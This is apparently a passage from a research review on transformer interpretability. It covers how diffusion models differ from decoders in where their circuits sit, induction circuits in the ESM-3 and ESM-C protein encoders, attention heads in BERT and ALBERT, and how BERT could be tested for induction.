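For Countdown, Kong and colleagues also tested the early layers directly by setting the selected components in layers 2 to 8 to zero. The diffusion model's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 35.2%, whereas removing the same number of random or later components left it at 89.4%. This is better evidence than gradient scores alone, but zeroing components can push a model into states it never normally enters. The starting accuracy is far above the 16.0% that Ye and colleagues report for Dream on their Countdown benchmark, so the puzzles or the selected examples must have been much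 easier.

The infilling result for Dream is less certain. Its average layer was 3.8 in the main comparison, which used three denoising steps, but 10.6 in a separate test with both two and four steps. Both averages are earlier than Qwen's 13.7, but the second is earlier by only about three layers instead of ten, which is a much weaker finding.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also finds important early layers in Dream, using activation patching on a different task, factual recall. Attention at the words naming the subject had a large effect in layers 0 to 5 and almost none from layer 6 onwards. A second peak, at the words naming the relation, appeared in layers 18 to 23. LLaDA-8B, which Ye and colleagues describe as trained from scratch, showed the same general pattern, so early attention in diffusion models is not just a leftover from converting a decoder. But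 the task involved facts about a subject named in the text, not a constraint on the whole answer, so the result doesn't show that global tasks cause the shift.

Kong and colleagues also found that single components were less specialised after retraining. Among the high-ranking components on the indirect object task, the median advantage of name tokens over other tokens was 0.90 in Qwen and 0.89 in LLaMA, compared with 0.31 in Dream and 0.05 in DiffuLLaMA. If the work is spread over more heads, patching one head at a time will produce smaller effects, which supports the pessimistic view of bidirectional circuits. On Greater-Than, however, LLaMA was already almost as unspecialised as Dream, as measured by the gap between a component's top two logits. The gap was 0.106 in LLaMA, 0.085 in Dream and 3.107 in Qwen, so the large contrast on that task comes from Qwen rather than from decoders in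 general.

None of these changes can be attributed to the mask alone. Dream was also trained on another 580 billion tokens with a new objective, and it generates answers differently. On Countdown, the decoder writes the equation from left to right and can use what it has already written, while the diffusion model starts with the whole equation hidden. How the mask is removed may also matter. *From Next-Token to Next-Block* (2025) criticises an earlier conversion method that opened the mask gradually and at random, because early tokens then attend to an incomplete and possibly misleading selection of later ones.

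A better control would continue training two copies of the same decoder on the same data with the same masked-token objective, one with the causal mask and one without it. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) shows that removing the mask is technically simple, since it converts a Qwen-style decoder by switching off causal attention during diffusion training without otherwise changing the architecture. Researchers could run path patching on both copies, with repeated windows to the left and right of the gap, to see whether next-token heads appear only in the copy without the mask.

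## Induction and copying heads in pretrained encoders

*Induction in Both Directions* (2026) studied small diffusion models, so it doesn't show whether large pretrained encoders also learn induction. The best evidence that some do comes from *Induction Meets Biology*, in which Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues examined how two protein encoders, ESM-3 and ESM-C, fill in a hidden amino acid by copying it from a repeated segment. There is much less evidence for text encoders such as BERT.

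### Hiding one amino acid in a repeat

Proteins are chains of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds. Both encoders treat each amino acid as one token. ESM-3 has 1.4 billion parameters and ESM-C has 600 million. Like BERT, they were trained to predict hidden tokens. ESM-3's training also included protein structure and function, but Pomerants and colleagues gave it only amino acid sequences.

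Each test sequence contains a segment that occurs exactly twice. The researchers hid one amino acid in one copy, and the model had to predict it with the other copy in view. They built three datasets:

- **Synthetic repeats:** 20,000 sequences of 200 random amino acids. A segment of 10 to 30 amino acids occurs twice, with up to 50 others between the copies.
- **Identical repeats:** 5,317 natural proteins with two exact copies of a segment.
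- **Approximate repeats:** 17,939 natural proteins whose two copies differ at up to half of their positions. The hidden amino acid is the same in both copies, but at least one of its neighbours differs.

ESM-3 correctly predicted 99.8% of the hidden amino acids in synthetic repeats, 99.0% in identical repeats and 79.0% in approximate ones. ESM-C was within one percentage point of ESM-3 on all three. Both models did much worse when one copy had extra or missing amino acids (42.9% for ESM-3 and 48.1% for ESM-C), and the researchers excluded such repeats. They also restricted the circuit analysis to sequences on which the models did well, so the circuits don't explain why the models fail on others.

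### Finding the circuit

For the corrupted input, the researchers left the copy with the gap unchanged and replaced every amino acid in the other copy with its most likely evolutionary substitute. For example, KLRHQLSFYGVAFALG became RIKYEIAYFAISYSIA. Substitution keeps the two inputs the same length, so they need no filler. But it removes both the context a head could match and the amino acid it should copy, so this comparison can't distinguish finding the source from copying it.

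The researchers estimated the effect of each head and MLP on the log probability of the right answer. They used attribution patching with five-step integrated gradients, the averaged-gradient method that Kong and colleagues applied to edges. This approximates activation patching rather than path patching, because each estimate includes the component's effects through every route to the output. They scored connections between components similarly, which is closer to path patching, but they didn't check those estimates by patching individual connections.

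They did use real replacements to test whole circuits. They kept the highest-scoring components, gave all the others their corrupted activations, and measured the average log probability *L* of the right answer:

faithfulness = (*L* of circuit − *L* of corrupted run) / (*L* of full model − *L* of corrupted run)

If *L* is −0.2 for the full model, −4.2 for the corrupted run and −0.8 for the circuit, the faithfulness is (−0.8 + 4.2)/(−0.2 + 4.2) = 3.4/4 = 0.85. To reach the 0.85 threshold, ESM-3 needed about 14% of its components for synthetic and identical repeats and about 17% for approximate repeats. ESM-C needed about 25% for all three types of repeat.

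These percentages count heads and MLPs together, but the circuits include a much larger share of the MLPs. ESM-3 has 48 layers with 24 heads and one MLP each, for a total of 1,200 components. Its circuits for approximate repeats contained 158 heads and 46 MLPs on average, which is 14% of the heads and nearly all the MLPs. However, about 3% of the neurons in each MLP layer were enough to keep most of the circuit's faithfulness.

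In both models, the circuit for approximate repeats also worked on exact repeats, and in ESM-3 it was more faithful on them than the circuits found on exact repeats. The reverse didn't hold, so approximate repeats seem to need all the components that exact repeats need, plus some others.

### The heads in the circuit

The researchers repeated the search five times on different samples and kept the heads that appeared in at least four of the circuits. This left 149 of ESM-3's 1,152 heads and 102 of ESM-C's 648. They then used a clustering algorithm to group these heads by their attention patterns and outputs. The induction score in the table averages two measures: how much tokens in each copy attend to the corresponding tokens in the other copy, and how strongly the head promotes the token it attends to most from the gap.

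| Group | Heads in ESM-3 | Heads in ESM-C | Induction score in ESM-3 | Induction score in ESM-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-offset heads | 99 | 62 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Amino-acid-biased heads | 43 | 28 | 0.045 | 0.041 |
| Induction heads | 7 | 12 | 0.650 | 0.493 |

A fixed-offset head attends a constant number of positions to the left or right, regardless of which tokens are there. Previous-token and next-token heads are the simplest cases. An amino-acid-biased head attends to certain amino acids wherever they occur. The seven induction heads in ESM-3 are in layers 23 to 42, while the fixed-offset heads occur throughout the model.

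The algorithm used the induction score as one of its features, so the high scores in the last row are partly a result of the clustering itself. The division between the other two groups is also less certain in ESM-C, where one of the two standard checks on the number of clusters supported two groups instead of three.

The small alphabet of 20 amino acids may explain why the circuit needs so many fixed-offset heads. In a random protein of 200 amino acids, each kind occurs about ten times, so matching one neighbour leaves about ten candidates. Matching a pair of neighbours still produces about 200/400 = 0.5 chance matches. In text, with BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, one neighbour on each side would usually identify the source.

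Another experiment suggests how much context the induction heads need. Pomerants and colleagues started with exact repeats, gradually mutated the copy without the gap, and tracked the induction heads' attribution. It held steady or rose at first, then dropped sharply at a mutation rate of 30–40% for repeats of length 10, about 70% for length 20, and 75–80% for length 30. Each of these rates leaves roughly six or seven amino acids unchanged. The heads may therefore depend on a minimum number of matches rather than the share of the segment that matches, although three lengths are too few to establish this.

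The models may also treat similar amino acids as partial matches. Many early neurons in the circuit respond to groups of amino acids that often replace one another in evolution, such as isoleucine and valine. If fixed-offset heads carry this information to neighbouring positions, an induction head could match two segments whose amino acids differ.

### Connections between the groups

The researchers averaged the estimated effects of the connections between groups to see how the groups interact. Larger numbers in this table for ESM-3 mean a stronger influence on the right answer.

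| Source | To fixed-offset heads | To induction heads | To MLPs | To output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 24.72 | 0.82 | 11.75 | 0.00 |
| Amino-acid-biased heads | 0.16 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 8.52 |
| Fixed-offset heads | 0.24 | 1.56 | 4.18 | 2.63 |
| Induction heads | 1.00 | 1.92 | 5.38 | 40.94 |
| MLPs | 0.52 | 2.02 | 1.55 | 65.51 |

The input strongly affects the fixed-offset heads but has very little direct effect on the induction heads, which affect the output far more than the fixed-offset heads do. This fits an induction circuit in which fixed-offset heads collect the context and induction heads use it to find the answer. But the MLPs affect the induction heads slightly more than the fixed-offset heads do, and the fixed-offset heads affect the MLPs more than they affect the induction heads. Some of the context therefore probably passes through MLPs before an induction head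 uses it.

The researchers also projected each group's output at the gap onto the vocabulary. The induction heads were the first to promote the right amino acid, in the middle layers, and the MLPs promoted it further in later layers. Neurons that respond to repeated segments often pushed the prediction away from the right amino acid.

The table averages only positive connections, so a pair of groups with one connection of 2 ranks above a pair with 100 connections of 1, even though the second pair could have a larger total effect. The averages also don't separate the query, key and value inputs of the induction heads, so they can't show whether fixed-offset heads supply context to both the query at the gap and the key at the source, as in the small diffusion models. ESM-C differs in that its input has a relatively strong direct influence on the induction heads.

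### Do the same heads copy in both directions?

In the published attention maps, tokens in each copy attend to their partners in the other. So some heads in both models attend in both directions, but this doesn't show that they also copy tokens in both directions.

The scores don't show whether the induction heads work in one direction or both. The attention part of the induction score averages over both directions, so a head that worked perfectly in one direction and not at all in the other would get 0.5 on that part. With a perfect copying score of 1, its induction score would be 0.75, which is higher than the average for either model's induction heads.

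The circuits don't settle it either, because they don't record positions. Pomerants and colleagues must have pooled the scores across positions, because the repeats begin at different places in different proteins, but they don't state how. They also didn't report separate causal scores for gaps in the first copy and gaps in the second. Their data include both kinds, so someone could split the examples and compare each induction head's effect when it reads from the left and from the right.

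### Neighbour heads in BERT

BERT has attention heads that could supply the context for induction. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark and colleagues (2019) averaged the attention of each of BERT-base's 144 heads over 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, put more than half of their attention on the previous token. Five others, two in layer 2 and one each in layers 1, 3 and 6, put more than half on the next token.

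These are fixed-offset heads with offsets of −1 and +1, but they are weak evidence for induction because attending to neighbours is useful for many other things, such as joining the pieces of a word. Clark and colleagues also didn't mask any words in the passages. An induction circuit needs these heads to attend to the neighbours of [MASK]. They probably do if they attend by position, but this experiment didn't test that.

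Strong attention also does not mean that a head affects the output. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of BERT's attention went to the [SEP] token, compared with about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly. But Clark and colleagues found that, from layer 5 onwards, changing the attention weights on [SEP] would have very little effect on BERT's loss. They suggest that heads attend to [SEP] when they have no useful computation to perform.

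Some of BERT's heads attend almost entirely in one direction, even without a causal mask. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) reports that three heads in layer 2 pay negligible attention to later tokens. It also concludes that BERT attends first to past tokens and then to future ones, as a human reader might. Clark and colleagues' neighbour heads suggest the opposite order, with next-token heads in layer 2.8 on average and previous-token heads in layer 5.25, but the two studies measured different things.

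Another BERT head, 5-4 (head 4 in layer 5), links mentions of the same person or thing. For 65% of mentions, it attended most to a correct earlier mention, compared with 52% for a rule that picks the nearest mention with the same main word. This resembles the matching step of induction, but the head matches mentions by what they refer to, and nobody has shown that it copies anything. The test counted only earlier mentions as correct, so it did not measure whether the head also matches later ones.

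### Moving a name to the gap in ALBERT

A model can fill a gap with a word from the context by induction, or by working out which word fits the meaning of the sentence. Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) studied the second method in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, using sentences such as "Paul tried to call George but [MASK] wasn't successful". The right name here is "Paul", but it would be "George" if the last word were "available".

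They concentrated on the largest version of ALBERT, a relative of BERT that reuses the same weights in all 12 layers. This model chose the right name in both sentences for 63 of 200 pairs, the best result among the encoders they tried. They then replaced one internal vector at a time with its value from the other sentence and measured the change in the model's preference between the two names. If the model favours "Paul" over "George" by 4 to 1, and a swap reduces this to 2 to 1, the effect is 4/2 = 2.

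Of the model's 64 heads, 23 had a significant effect in at least one layer and at one kind of position. Yamakoshi and colleagues propose this sequence for the main ones:

1. Heads 8 and 11 carry information from the last word to other places in the sentence, such as the comma.
2. Heads 45 and 53 write this information at the two names.
3. In the final layer, head 60 attends from [MASK] to one of the names and so decides the prediction.

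If this is right, the information first moves left from "successful", past [MASK], to the names, and then right from the names to [MASK]. A causal mask would block the leftward step. The route would be an example, in a pretrained text encoder, of information changing direction on its way to the output.

The links between these steps are still uncertain because each swap shows only a total effect. The result Yamakoshi and colleagues cite for head 8 is in layer 10, too late to influence head 45 in layer 8. Head 11's effect in layer 6 comes early enough, and path patching from head 11 to head 45 would show whether the two are connected.

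Some of the pattern appears in other encoders. RoBERTa-large showed similar effects for whole layers, but in the smaller models information moved mainly from the last word directly to [MASK]. When the verb alone determined the answer, as in "They tried to call George but [MASK] weren't", ALBERT also relied on a more direct route from the verb to [MASK].

This causal study examines a text encoder that picks a name from its context, but it doesn't test induction, because no part of the sentence repeats. There appears to be no published causal test of induction heads in BERT, RoBERTa or ModernBERT, although a wider search might find one.

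### Attention, copying and causal effect

Researchers label heads "induction heads" or "copying heads" based on different kinds of evidence. Some evidence shows that the head attends to the token it should copy, and some shows that its OV matrix copies whatever token it attends to. The most demanding standard is that changing the head's output changes the prediction. A head can meet any one of these standards without meeting the others.

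Induction heads have a different attention pattern in an encoder. A decoder's induction head attends to the token after the match, and *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) uses "anti-induction" for attention to the match itself. When an encoder fills in a masked token, the answer is at the matching position in the other copy, so induction in an encoder looks like anti-induction in a decoder. Heads that attend to identical tokens, such as the Matching Heads in MiniLM, produce the same pattern at every visible token. A researcher can tell these heads from induction heads at [MASK], where a head has no token to match and has to rely on the context.

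A copying OV matrix is even less specific. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites an experiment in which removing heads from lowest to highest copying score reduced a model's total copying capacity almost steadily from the first head on. Copying therefore seems to be spread over nearly all heads, and the study identifies induction heads by their attention instead. In BERT, an OV test must also account for an extra nonlinear layer between the final residual stream and the vocabulary.

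A head's attention only partly predicts its causal effect. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) gave decoders a sequence of random tokens followed by a copy of it. They patched each head's output from this run into one whose first half had different tokens, and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct next token. In Llama-2-7b, this effect correlated with the head's attention to the token it should copy at 0.63, so attention accounts for about 40% of the variance in the effect.

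The table applies these standards to the heads reported in pretrained encoders.

| Heads | Attention pattern | Copying | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads in ESM-3 and ESM-C | Yes | Yes, judged by outputs and not by weights | Estimated with gradients |
| Fixed-offset heads in ESM-3 and ESM-C | Yes | Very little | Estimated with gradients |
| Amino-acid-biased heads in ESM-3 and ESM-C | Yes | Very little | Estimated with gradients |
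| Previous-token and next-token heads in BERT | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Head 5-4 in BERT | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Head 60 in ALBERT | Inferred from swapped keys | Not reported | Yes, from swaps at single places |
| Matching Heads in MiniLM | Yes | Not reported | Yes, from path patching |

Fixed-offset heads don't need to copy the answer, so their low copying scores don't count against them. The protein induction heads come closest to meeting all three standards, but they lack a direct test. Pomerants and colleagues replaced the activations of everything outside the circuit and report no experiment that removes only the induction heads.

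### How to test BERT for induction

A researcher would first test whether BERT can do the task by repeating a series of random tokens, masking one of them in either copy, and checking whether BERT predicts it. The tokens should be random because real text offers other ways to fill the gap. Feucht and colleagues found that after they disabled the heads that copy single tokens in Llama-2-7b, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still copy English words, because other heads copy whole words by meaning.

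The test sequences should keep [CLS] at the start. Olsson and colleagues noticed that without a start-of-sequence token, some decoder heads that matched contexts in real text got unusually low scores on artificial sequences.

If BERT succeeds, the next step is to remove the heads that attend most strongly from [MASK] to the matching token. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) does this in decoders by replacing the outputs of the top 1% and 3% of heads with their averages, then doing the same to random heads from the same layers. In BERT-base, that would be one head and four heads. The probability of the hidden token is a safer measure of the effect than the in-context learning score used by Olsson and colleagues. When they removed other kinds of heads, in-context learning often seemed to improve, because their score measures how much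 the context helps, and context can help more when a model has become worse at ordinary prediction.

A path-level test would be more precise. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) describes one for decoders that replaces a source token's value in all heads at once, but only where one particular later token attends to it. In BERT, the attending token would be [MASK] and the source would be the matching token in the other copy. Running the test with the source on the left and then on the right would show whether BERT copies in both directions.

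Even this test could understate how much BERT copies if positions other than the source also hold the answer, as other positions held the masking rate in the small diffusion models. The researcher would have to replace the values at those positions too and compare the effect with that of replacing the source alone.
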